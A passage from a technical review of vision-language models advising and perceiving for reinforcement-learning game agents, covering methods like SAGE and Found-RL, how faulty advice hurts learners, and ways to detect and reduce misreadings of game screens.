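*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) extends the method, now named SAGE. SAGE has no 10% rule, so the harness executes the VLM's suggestion whenever the learner's entropy exceeds the threshold. SAGE also trains the learner to copy the advice.

The researchers changed the training because advised actions distort PPO, which assumes that the learner's own policy chose the actions it learns from. If the learner gives a move a probability of 5%, that move should appear in about 5% of the samples from that state, but an adviser that always suggests it makes it appear every time. PPO also stops rewarding an increase once an action's probability has grown by 20% in one update. The update therefore does little to raise a move from 5% to beyond 6%, so even excellent advice may have little effect.

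The 2025 threshold of 0.9 limited this problem. With four actions, entropy that high means every action still has a probability of at least about 5%. At 0.75, the threshold in most of the SAGE experiments, one action can have a probability of zero.

SAGE therefore splits the loss, the quantity that training minimises, by who chose the action:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} - c_H \mathcal{H}}_{\text{learner's own steps}} + \underbrace{\beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{clone}}}_{\text{advised steps}} + \underbrace{c_v\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}}_{\text{all steps}}$$

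The entropy term $\mathcal{H}$ discourages the learner from becoming certain too early. The value term trains a critic, the part of the learner that estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The constants $c_H$, $\beta$ and $c_v$ set the strength of each term. The cloning term is behavioural cloning with a weight on each piece of advice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clone}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[w_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big], \qquad w_t = \min\big(e^{\hat{A}_t/0.5},\ 20\big)$$

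The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of how much better the advised action turned out than the critic expected.

| Advantage | Weight |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14 |
| −0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 7.4 |

The weight is an exponential, so it is always positive. SAGE therefore copies bad advice less strongly than good advice, but still copies it. In FrozenLake, a fall from a position that the critic values at 0.9 has an advantage of about −0.9, which reduces the weight to 0.17. Early in training, the critic might value the same position at only 0.05. The fall would then have a weight of 0.90, and SAGE would copy the fatal move almost as strongly as a neutral one.

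The split also removes part of the correction that Merler and colleagues relied on, because SAGE applies PPO's policy update only to the learner's own steps. On an advised step, nothing directly lowers a bad action's probability. The update can lower it only after the learner has become confident enough to act alone, tried the bad action and done badly. If this makes the learner undecided again, the harness can supply the same stored advice, and the learner goes back to copying it.

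This loop follows from the equations, but the researchers did not report observing it. They did warn of a related danger, that copying a mistake can make the learner more certain of it and so less likely to get help in similar states.

### Where the advice helped and where it hurt

Bonetta and colleagues tested SAGE on six main tasks. FrozenLake had a new map in every episode, so the learner could not memorise one route. Fetch, GoToDoor and LavaGap are grid worlds from the MiniGrid library. In Fetch the player picks up a named object, in GoToDoor it walks to a named door, and in LavaGap it crosses a wall of lava through a gap. In EZPoints, the player builds a formula that equals 12 from two playing cards. In CardMaze, the player has to pick the card that matches a given suit five times in a row, and a mistake resets the count.

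The advisers were Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 3 27B, and the comparison conditions were random advice and advice from a rule-based expert. Each learner trained for 100,000 steps and then played new episodes without an adviser. The scores below are averages of three runs. They are peak scores, so they don't show whether a learner later got worse.

| Task | No advice | Qwen alone | Guided by Qwen | Gemma alone | Guided by Gemma | Random advice | Expert advice |
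|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0 | 0.117 | 0.103 | 0 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.697 |
| EZPoints | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | −3.4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| CardMaze | 0.007 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.663 |
| Fetch | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.456 |
| GoToDoor | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.115 | 0.268 |
| LavaGap | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.945 |

The guided learner did better than the unguided one in seven of the twelve combinations of VLM and task, the same in one and worse in four, though some of the differences are within the variation between runs.

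#### CardMaze

Qwen scored 0 on CardMaze by itself, but the learner it advised scored a perfect 1. The game's rewards may have contributed little to that score, because a learner trained with DAgger scored 0.993 without using them. In DAgger, the VLM labels every state the learner visits, and the learner copies the labels.

A more likely explanation is that copying averages out errors that vary. Suppose the VLM picks the right card 40% of the time and each of the three wrong cards 20% of the time. It would get five cards in a row right about 1% of the time. But the right card would be its most common answer, so a learner that copied many of these answers and then always chose the card it rated most probable would never fail. If the VLM had always confused spades with clubs, the learner would have copied that mistake.

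#### LavaGap

In LavaGap, the models' advice clearly hurt learning. The agent scored 0.945 both without advice and with expert advice, so there was no room to improve. Qwen's advice reduced the score to 0.688, and Gemma's advice and random advice both reduced it to 0.

Qwen did this with only about 2,000 queries, or 2% of the training steps, although the harness could reuse stored answers. When a learner in SAGE is undecided, it executes the adviser's moves instead of its own, so bad advice replaces the exploration that would have solved the task. The learner then copies those moves.

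Methods other than SAGE also did poorly on LavaGap. DAgger and LVLM2P, which copies a full set of action probabilities from the VLM, both scored 0. RL-VLM-F, which learns a reward from the VLM's judgements, scored 0.190.

These learners might have recovered with more training. Bonetta and colleagues extended training to 5 million steps only with the expert adviser, so their experiments don't show how long it takes to unlearn Gemma's advice.

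#### Choosing an adviser

A model's score when playing alone is a poor guide to how useful its advice is. Gemma did much worse than Qwen when it played EZPoints alone, but the learner it advised reached the maximum score of 10, while Qwen's learner stayed at 0. In FrozenLake, Gemma never finished a game, but the researchers observed that it often suggested sensible moves towards the goal. In the MiniGrid tasks, it often misunderstood what the actions did. Its advice for GoToDoor led to a score of 0.010, compared with 0.115 for random advice, which suggests that its errors there followed a pattern.

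Perfect advice wasn't always best either. In CardMaze, expert advice gave an average score of 0.663, and Bonetta and colleagues suggest that some variety in the VLM's suggestions may help the learner generalise. But the average and spread are consistent with two successful runs and one failure, which is weak evidence. After 5 million steps, the learner with expert advice scored 1.

#### FrozenLake on new maps

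The low FrozenLake scores seem to come mainly from bad advice. With the same learning method, replacing Qwen with the expert raised the score from 0.103 to 0.697. After 5 million steps, the score with the expert reached 0.997, while the learner without advice was still at 0.003.

Bonetta and colleagues give two examples of misread boards. In one, the VLM reported holes below, left and right of the player but could not place them correctly. In the other, it described the cell below as safe ground and sent the player into the only hole nearby. They suggest that the errors may come from how the model processes images, or from pixel-art grids being too rare in its training data. They tested neither explanation, and the comparison with the expert shows only how much the bad advice hurt the agent's performance.

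### Which parts of SAGE mattered

Bonetta and colleagues removed the weighting and the cloning term in turn. Without weighting, the learner copied all advice equally.

| Task | Full SAGE (Qwen) | No weighting (Qwen) | No cloning (Qwen) | Full SAGE (expert) | No cloning (expert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.103 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.697 | 0 |
| EZPoints | 0 | 0 | −2.41 | 10 | −3.04 |
| CardMaze | 1 | 0.977 | 0 | 0.663 | 0 |
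| Fetch | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.060 | 0.456 | 0.020 |
| GoToDoor | 0.147 | 0.160 | 0.069 | 0.268 | 0 |
| LavaGap | 0.688 | 0.670 | 0 | 0.945 | 0 |

SAGE's weighting gave no consistent benefit. It raised the score slightly in three tasks, lowered it in two and made no difference in one, and these changes were all within the variation between runs. The researchers therefore treat it as optional. This counts against the idea that rewards filter the advice, because the weighting is the part of SAGE meant to do that.

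Without cloning, every score fell, even with expert advice. On LavaGap, a learner with perfect advice but no cloning scored 0, although an unaided learner solves the task.

The split loss probably explains this. SAGE excluded advised steps from PPO's policy update, so if the researchers removed only the cloning term, those steps no longer trained the policy. A learner that starts out undecided everywhere would follow advice at almost every step, learn almost nothing from it and stay undecided.

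This result does not refute the 2025 experiment, although Bonetta and colleagues describe the version without cloning as similar to it. The 2025 learner did use advised steps in PPO, followed advice on only a tenth of its undecided steps, and learned a single fixed map.

### Limiting the adviser's influence

Other systems limit how long or how strongly the adviser can influence the learner. VARL, from *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), mainly uses a time limit. The learner uses Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning method in which a critic scores individual actions. At a few points in training, GPT-5 reviews a batch of recorded steps and suggests an action for each. A cloning term pulls the policy towards these suggestions, but the harness doesn't execute them directly.

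For most tasks, Wu and colleagues removed this term after 30,000 steps, in runs of up to 500,000 steps. They needed only three rounds of 500 samples. VARL learned faster than plain SAC on robot and household tasks.

VARL also has a gate, which turns cloning off when the advice matches the action that the critic already rates highest. This keeps the learner from settling on one action too quickly, but it doesn't filter out mistakes. If the critic has learned that an advised action is bad, the advice won't match the critic's top-rated action, so cloning stays on and protection against bad advice comes from the deadline instead.

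In tests on a drawer-opening task, a very large cloning weight clearly reduced success, and a later deadline made it slightly harder for the learner to improve on the advice. Wu and colleagues conclude that VARL does not depend on the accuracy of the VLM's output, but this remains unproven because they did not test it with a deliberately bad adviser.

Found-RL, by Qu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Found-RL*, has a gate that can reject advice. It trains a small driving policy in the CARLA simulator. One of its methods compares the critic's scores for the advised action and the learner's own action:

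$$A_t = Q(o_t, a_t^{\text{VLM}}) - Q(o_t, a_t^{\pi})$$

Here $o_t$ is what the learner observes. The learner copies the advice only if $A_t$ is positive. An advised action that the critic rates below the learner's own gets a weight of zero, whereas SAGE would give it a small positive weight. The gate depends on the critic's accuracy, which is low early in training.

A second method, value-margin regularisation, trains the critic to rate the advised action above the one the learner took, whether or not the advice is good. Qu and colleagues gradually reduced the influence of both methods because strong guidance throughout training can limit exploration.

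The adviser was a version of InternVL3-1B fine-tuned on 1.37 million steps from the same simulator. The images were computer-drawn views from above, but fine-tuning had made them familiar to the model. The table gives the share of routes each system completed successfully. DrQ-v2 is a method for learning control from images.

| Test | Learner | Adviser alone | No advice | Gated copying | Value margin |
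|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | SAC | 49% | 3% | 8% | 31% |
| Leaderboard | DrQ-v2 | 49% | 38% | 46% | 60% |
| NoCrash, training town | SAC | 68% | 4% | 30% | 56% |
| NoCrash, training town | DrQ-v2 | 68% | 66% | 54% | 56% |
| NoCrash, new town | SAC | 60% | 7% | 29% | 47% |
| NoCrash, new town | DrQ-v2 | 60% | 77% | 63% | 69% |

The advice helped when the adviser drove better than the unaided learner. When the learner was about as good as the adviser or better, its success rate fell by 8 to 14 points with advice. No single drop is conclusive, because each method had only three runs and their results varied widely, but the pattern resembles LavaGap, where the advice could do little to improve the learner's performance and could make it worse.

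When Qu and colleagues relaxed the adviser's guidance early in training for SAC with gated copying, the policy collapsed, so they kept the guidance constant. A learner that has only copied the adviser may not yet be able to act well without it. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) describes a related approach for robots, in which a VLA gives sparse, temporary guidance.

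### When the model judges instead of advising

A VLM can also supply the reward, and its mistakes are then harder to correct than bad advice about actions. An agent can test such advice against the real reward, but it treats a false positive (a reward for something it did not achieve) as success. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, used CLIP-type encoders to reward agents whose behaviour seemed to match written instructions. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards even for falling off cliffs. In MiniGrid, plain PPO scored 24.9, but adding the VLM's rewards lowered this to 12.4 or 19.4, depending on the reward model. The researchers attributed many of the VLM's missed successes to MiniGrid's abstract shapes, which they considered outside its training distribution. In a test with simulated errors, however, false positives did more harm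 than missed successes, even though each false reward was only a tenth the size of a real one. Generative VLMs also produce false positives. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a robot full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel when the robot was still holding it above the towel. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot policy trained only on a VLM's rewards earned more and more of them but never completed its task.

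### When wrong advice is harmless, useful or damaging

Wrong advice is mostly harmless if the learner follows it rarely, keeps trying other actions and can find the real reward. The first FrozenLake system met these conditions, with one fixed map and a learner that ignored the VLM on at least 90% of its steps on average. Its success is weak evidence of how well a learner would do if it always followed the advice when undecided.

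Advice with many errors is useful if it leads the learner to rewards it would otherwise miss. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, tested this on a MiniGrid task in which the player had to find a key, unlock a door and fetch a box. They took a program that a text-only language model had written for the task and replaced one or two of its skills, such as finding the key, with random actions. The learner still learned faster with this damaged advice than with no advice.

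Kadkol and Wong also noticed that learners trained directly on the adviser's actions tended to copy its mistakes and had to unlearn them later. They therefore taught the learner which states were promising, but not which action to take in those states. In their notation, training starts with $Q(o,a) = V(o)$ for every action $a$, so the learner has no initial preference for the adviser's moves.

Random actions are a mild error, though, because a player moving at random will sometimes find the key anyway. A fixed wrong rule can be worse. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simple game without threats that the learner could master unaided. Adding the seemingly harmless rule that the player should always go up when on a ladder made learning much worse.

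A misread sprite is more like the ladder rule than random noise. If a VLM always mistakes one kind of safe tile for a hole, it will steer the learner away from that tile on every map. This is most damaging when the learner copies the advice and the only good route crosses such tiles, or when the learner would have found the route by itself. If other routes exist, the same error may add only a few steps.

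None of these studies gave a learner an adviser that repeatedly made one known misreading and measured how long the learner took to recover. This would be easy to test in FrozenLake, where researchers could make the expert adviser misread a single type of tile and vary how often the learner follows its advice.

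## How unreliable readings and advice can be detected

A harness can reject a bad reading only if some signal marks it as doubtful. In SAGE, the learner's entropy triggers requests for advice, but it measures how undecided the learner is, not whether the VLM is right. A signal that the VLM may be wrong has to come from its own output, a second reading, the image or the game.

### Stated confidence

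The simplest method is to prompt the model for a confidence score with its answer. Researchers judge these scores in two ways. Calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE), the most common measure according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is usually computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

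$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall into bin $b$. The other measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help detect misreadings. If a model reads 80% of frames correctly and always reports 80% confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the misread frames get the same score as the correct ones.

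*Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah et al., 2025) tested models' confidence scores on 30 Minecraft tasks. It measured how far confidence differed from accuracy (ECE, lower is better) and how well confidence separated correct from incorrect answers (AUROC, higher is better). GPT-4V had an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.69. Two models built for Minecraft did worse, with ECEs of 0.49 and 0.43 and AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.58, so training on a game does not guarantee useful confidence scores. Prompting GPT-4V to plan before answering lowered its ECE to 0.15 and raised its AUROC to 0.82.

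Yu and colleagues also reduced ECE by 0.04 to 0.07 by having the agent repeatedly sample actions, reinterpret the scene or consider hypothetical situations. But the starting ECE for the three methods ranged from 0.18 to 0.25. Unless the set-ups differed in some other way, the measurements vary by about as much as the reported gains.

Training can improve confidence scores much more. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL on ten benchmarks, mostly about mathematics and diagrams, before and after training it with a method called VL-Calibration.

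| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.537 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.081 | 0.561 | 0.768 |

They then edited the replies to see whether confidence depended on what the model had written. When they swapped the final answer for a different one, the untrained 4B model's confidence stayed almost unchanged in 58–72% of cases, and the trained model's in 78–89%. Confidence responded least to errors in the image description. It also did not consistently fall when the model wrote something like "wait, let me recheck".

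The model still had the image during these tests, so its confidence could have come from the picture instead of the text. But if so, a description that contradicted the picture should have lowered that confidence. Trained confidence scores probably help identify the kinds of question a model often gets wrong, but are much less useful for finding one misread sprite in an easy frame.

*VL-Calibration* (2026) argues that when a model gives only one confidence score, language priors can hide its doubt about what it sees. Its training method therefore teaches the model to give separate scores for seeing and reasoning. Yang and colleagues combined the two with a harmonic mean, so that a high reasoning score can't hide a low score for seeing. For example, 0.2 for seeing and 0.9 for reasoning give 0.33.

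Detectors that judge the reply from outside the model can also miss errors. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes one that was over 90% confident in 48 wrong answers out of 1,953 test examples. These errors clustered in visual benchmarks, where the answers sounded plausible but did not match the image.

### Token probabilities

A model also assigns a probability to each token it writes. Low probabilities can show that two symbols were similarly likely for a cell, even if the reply expresses no doubt. However, many closed models don't provide these probabilities. The probabilities also measure the model's confidence in its text, and that confidence may come from prior expectations instead of the image.

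In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) gradually added noise to the part of each image that contained the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, but confidence, averaged over all the tokens in the reply, hardly changed.

Averaging can also hide doubt about one part of a reading. Suppose a model transcribes a 525-cell Pac-Man map with a probability of 0.999 for every cell except one, which has a probability of 0.5. The geometric mean is still 0.998, but the lowest cell probability would reveal the problem.

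Developers can correct overconfident scores by fitting an adjustment to examples with known answers. In four text-only models tested in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), externally calibrated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03–0.11, compared with 0.16–0.27 for stated confidence. An adjustment fitted to one kind of image may not work for another. On three tasks with retinal photographs, *FOCUS* (2026) reports average ECEs of 0.26–0.44 for general multimodal models and 0.18–0.21 for medical ones. This only weakly suggests that calibration is worse on unfamiliar images, because the models differed in more than their training images.

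For vision-language-action models, *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a small network to predict whether a robot should request human help, based on the uncertainty of each action token. This can detect uncertainty before the robot moves, but may miss cases where the model confidently misreads the scene.

### Agreement among repeated samples

The Pac-Man tests by Wang and colleagues show what repeated readings can and can't detect.

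| Reading test | Result |
|---|---|
| One starting map, ten readings using the most probable output | Ten identical, correct texts |
| 24 screenshots, one reading each using the most probable output | 24 of 24 maps correct |
| The same screenshots, three random samples each | 69 of 72 maps correct |
| Majority vote for each cell over those three samples | 24 of 24 maps correct |
| Two starting maps the model had failed to read, four extra random samples each | Neither recovered |
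| Full maps during live play | 18 of 20 correct |

The ten identical texts show that the reading is stable but not that it is accurate, because a model that always chooses its most probable output should give the same text for the same image whether that text is right or wrong. The reading was correct here, but only a comparison with the true map could show that.

Random samples are more informative because they can differ. The three errors in 37,800 cells were two boundary walls read as empty and a ghost read as the door of the ghost house. In each case, a majority vote with the other two samples corrected the error. If such errors were independent, with a probability $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00008 per cell, the majority would be wrong with a probability of at most about $3\varepsilon^2$, and the share of maps with an error would fall from about 1 in 24 to 1 in 100,000.

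That figure is too optimistic. The errors on the two failed starting maps were not independent, so extra samples did not help. In that test, which also included six easy images, extra sampling raised the total decoding time from 89 to 446 seconds.

Wang and colleagues saw the same clustering in another test, with 117 readings of 32 images. Eight readings were malformed, all from the same two images, and the other 109 were exactly right. A format check would have caught every error in that test, but it would have missed both map errors in live play.

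### Hidden cells and the "unknown" label

In both map errors during live play, the model reported empty floor in a cell whose contents were hidden. The prompt included an instruction to write a question mark when a character, a fruit or the score display covered a cell. If a ghost covers a cell completely, the image looks the same with or without a pellet underneath, so "empty" is an unsupported claim even if it turns out to be true.

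The distinction matters because the player has to eat every ordinary pellet to clear the level. A harness that records "unknown" can check the cell again when the ghost moves, but a record of "empty" gives no reason to check, and the agent may never go back for a pellet that was there. If every sample reports "empty", their agreement would make the guess look reliable.

However, the safety check in the same system often rejected every move, mainly because ghost headings were missing. A harness therefore also needs a rule for how to act when information is missing.

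Offering models a "cannot determine" option does not ensure that they use it. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed furniture in front of objects in rooms rendered in the simulator AI2-THOR. They asked multiple-choice questions about positions, depth and size, and "cannot determine" was the right answer when less than 5% of the object remained visible.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Correctly chose "cannot determine" |
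|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% |
| Random guessing | 32.3% | 23.3% |

GPT-5.4 chose "cannot determine" about as often as a random guesser would. GPT-4o did best on questions about hidden objects but worst on answerable ones, which suggests general caution more than an ability to recognise missing evidence. The models did well when asked directly whether an object was visible, so they could often tell that it was hidden but still answered questions about it.

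Prompting GPT-5-mini to assess visibility before answering raised its correct abstentions from 8.4% to 30.4%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful a mistake would be. It may be worthwhile next to a FrozenLake hole, if the harness has a safe alternative such as taking another look.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that tests with an explicit "unanswerable" option do not show whether a model would abstain unprompted. It also warns that artificial clues can reveal which questions are unanswerable. One earlier test made questions unanswerable by blanking out table cells, and a classifier could identify them over 99% of the time without seeing the question.

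### Agreement across questions, views and models

A second reading is more useful if it is likely to fail in different ways from the first. Enlarging a crop around the player gives each sprite more visual tokens and changes how the sprite lines up with those tokens. If the model reads the crop differently from the full frame, it may have misread a small or badly aligned object. The crop can't settle what an ambiguous sprite represents, and it may remove context that would have helped.

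Asking the same model a different question about the image can also reveal a hallucination. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a model that had described a potted plant answered "no" when asked whether the image contained one. Such contradictions were a reliable sign of hallucination in a manual check of 100 short questions for each of two older LLaVA models. This test misses any error that the model repeats in both answers.

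Asking a model the same question about an scene from different viewpoints can prove that it made an error, even when the correct answer is unknown. Zhang and colleagues asked models about the relative size of two real objects photographed from different positions. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself on 30 of 35 pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 23. The objects had not changed size, so at least one answer in each contradiction was wrong. If a model gives the same answer from both positions, both answers may still be wrong.

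Different models share some weaknesses. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) compared three CLIP-type image classifiers on sketches and found that they shared about 30% of their worst-handled classes. A second model can therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

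### Distance from known images

A harness can compare a frame's encoder vector with the vectors of frames on which it has already tested the model. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar style or scene. But this check can miss errors in images that resemble familiar ones. A photograph-like dog with a fifth leg may be very close to ordinary pictures of dogs, and the hidden Pac-Man cells appeared on a familiar map. The check also produces false alarms when the model can read a new style well.

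Conformal prediction uses known examples in a different way. It returns a set of possible labels instead of one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right label. For a 90% guarantee based on 99 labelled frames:

1. Calculate a score for each frame that is higher when the model finds the true label less plausible.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new frame, keep every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

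If the new frame comes from the same source as the others, its true label's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90. In FrozenLake, the agent could take a step if the set were {ice}, but would treat {ice, hole} like the "unknown" label.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration and test frames could be shuffled together without changing their joint probability. If the new frames are harder, their true labels will tend to have higher scores and the set will omit them more often. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that changing only how often each label occurred broke the guarantee. Game frames can also violate exchangeability because an agent's mistakes may take it to situations absent from the calibration frames.

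Sharma and Dutta calibrated their classifiers on photographs so that 90% of prediction sets would contain the right label (90% coverage), then tested them on other images. On sketches, average coverage fell only to about 86%. However, 10–12% of classes had coverage below 70%, which would almost never happen by chance if the coverage guarantee held, and the worst had zero coverage. Average coverage fell further, to 65–82%, on photographs chosen for being hard to classify, so style was not the only problem.

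The sets also contained the right label 97–99% of the time when the classifier's first choice was right, but only 65–75% of the time when it was wrong and a backup was needed. Performance on photographs barely predicted which classes would fail as sketches (correlations of 0.06–0.19). A harness calibrated this way might miss one particular sprite every time even though its average coverage looked acceptable.

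Even with a 99.9% coverage target, CLIP's worst class reached only 31%, and the average prediction set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels, too many to be useful for choosing a move. Recalibrating with labelled sketches of every class raised the worst-class coverage to about 75%.

Changing how a model runs can also invalidate the calibration. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models and found average coverage of 90.2% when the settings matched those used for calibration, but lower coverage when they did not. A developer who changes a harness's settings should therefore recalibrate, even if the game stays the same.

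### Checking against what the game does next

A reading can also be checked against what happens in the game. If the cell to the right is floor, pressing "right" should normally move the player there. This feedback can contradict the model even when all of the model's sampled readings agree, because it does not depend on how the model reads the picture. For example, the later version of the Pac-Man harness could use such feedback to correct its memory without reading the screen again.

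This check covers only the moves the agent tries. If the model mistakes a wall for floor, the agent bumps into it and the harness can correct the map. But if the model mistakes floor for a wall, the agent avoids the cell, so the error can last indefinitely. If the model mistakes a hole for ice, the agent discovers the error only by falling in.

Readings can be checked against the game's known rules before the agent moves, for example by rejecting a reading with five ghosts in a game that has four. But in the live Pac-Man test, seven of 138 readings of the characters contained a mistake about the ghosts, and only one of the seven had the wrong number. The other six put a ghost in the wrong place or state, so counting ghosts would not have caught them.

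The harness's response to a warning also matters. When the Pac-Man harness rejected the reading with five ghosts, it also discarded the player's correct position. Checking each part separately would have kept that position and still flagged the ghosts.

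## What reduces the errors

Developers can reduce errors by changing the input image, the model's training, the decoding method, or the harness that carries out the model's replies. Warning an agent that a reading is doubtful helps only if the agent can get a better reading.

### Easier pictures

The easiest remedies change the input rather than the model. Enlarging the whole frame roughly doubled detection scores in Atari games. A harness can also crop the frame and enlarge the crop. If it draws the 8 by 8 FrozenLake map at 512 by 512 pixels, each cell covers four visual tokens of 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the three-by-three block around the player to the same size raises that to about 28 tokens per cell. The crop contains every cell the player can reach in one move, but usually not the goal, so the model also needs the full frame or the goal's coordinates. The harness must locate the player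 before cropping, and the extra image takes more computation.

Printing coordinates on the picture lets a model find a cell by reading text instead of judging distances. Text inside the squares greatly helped two of the three models in the earlier test on plain grids. But GPT-4o and GLM-5.1 still did badly at checking old notes against a FrozenLake picture with coordinates in every cell. An 8-pixel tile also has no room for a label unless the harness enlarges the frame first.

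A harness can also mark objects with boxes or numbers, so the model chooses among them instead of having to find them. If a separate detector places the marks, its mistakes affect the model too. The model can still misunderstand a marked object, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it dismissed a labelled key card in Pokémon Red.

Reading the state from the game's memory is the most reliable aid, but it avoids the visual problem instead of solving it. Correct coordinates improved play in every Atari comparison. A similar gap appears in ALFWorld, a simulator of household tasks that supplies a text description with each picture. *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removed the text. A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model succeeded in 6% of tasks without it, compared with 18% in earlier work that included it. A version trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 4% without the text, compared with 22%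 with it. The set-ups differed in other ways, so the text may not account for the whole gap.

Wei and colleagues also noticed that models given both inputs relied heavily on the text and made little use of the picture. An agent developed with both inputs may perform poorly in a commercial game that provides only pixels.

### Perfect input still leaves a decision problem

In their Pac-Man study, Wang and colleagues also built an agent that used no pictures. At each step, Qwen3.5-9B received the maze as text, along with positions and available exits, and chose one of the open directions. The test used eight mazes of 15 by 15 cells, each with four ghosts and 118 pellets. The player had three extra lives and at most 512 moves. Before training, the model cleared none of 96 games.

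It had no image to misread, so the failure came from its decisions or from difficulty with the text map. Wang and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning, comparing groups of twelve games from the same starting position:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j=1}^{12} R_j$$

$R_i$ is the reward for game $i$, and $A_i$ determines how much more or less likely every move in that game becomes. If all twelve games fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing. Training therefore began with a 7 by 7 maze, one ghost and nine pellets, and grew harder over seven stages.

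After about 175 hours of training, the agent cleared 78 of 96 games. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers also used the eight test mazes to choose which version of the model to report. However, a version that had cleared 77 of 96 games cleared none of 96 on larger mazes with 192 pellets.

A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, had the same difficulty without special training. It played one maze with no extra lives, receiving the maze as either text or a picture, along with structured data about the game. When it chose every step, it cleared none of 50 games with either format, so better input alone would have helped it little. When a harness offered it ready-made routes, it cleared 14 of 50 with text and 10 of 50 with pictures.

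### Training a model to read one game

For the version of Pac-Man with screenshots, Wang and colleagues trained the model's vision in two stages. They first froze the language model and trained the encoder and connector to transcribe screenshots. Then they froze the encoder and connector and trained a small set of added weights in the language model to answer questions about the screen. The first stage took 6,000 updates and the second 1,000. The table gives the share of maps that each version transcribed without error.

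| Training | Screenshots of level 1 | Unseen family of layouts | Unseen maze sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual parts, one maze size | 48.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Visual parts, several sizes | 75.5% | 78.1% | 84.3% |
| Several sizes, then the language model | 80.4% | 79.7% | 87.5% |

The 48.2% already reflects visual training. Wang and colleagues don't report the original model's result on this test, so the full gain is unknown.

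Whole-map scores also exaggerate the change in perception. If errors in a 525-cell map were independent, raising cell accuracy from 99.86% to 99.96% would raise the share of perfect maps from 48.2% to 80.4%. But one wrong cell can block a route, so the improvement may still matter in play.

Using several maze sizes brought most of the improvement. The language stage added 26 correct maps out of 531 on level 1, but only one out of 64 on the unseen layouts. The researchers trained the visual parts first so that the language model could not memorise familiar mazes. They did not compare this with the reverse order or with training everything together, so the benefit of the order is unproven.

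The reader learned more than a few specific maps, but all the screenshots came from the same game, so the test doesn't show whether the skill would carry over to new artwork.

### Training across many games

Qi, Li and colleagues tested a broader visual skill in *Game Ground Bench*, a benchmark of 1,335 screenshots from 104 modern games. The model answers questions such as where the nearest Ferrari is in a racing game by drawing a box around the object. An answer counts as correct if the overlap between the model's box and the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover.

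Reinforcement learning on just 500 images, with larger rewards for greater overlap, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 33.8% to 45.9%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 44.3%. Performance on photographs stayed about the same. Versions trained on a single genre show how much of the gain carries over.

| Tested genre | Before training | Trained on one other genre (average) | Trained on this genre | Trained on all genres |
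|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person shooters | 30.8% | 37.0% | 45.7% | 43.4% |
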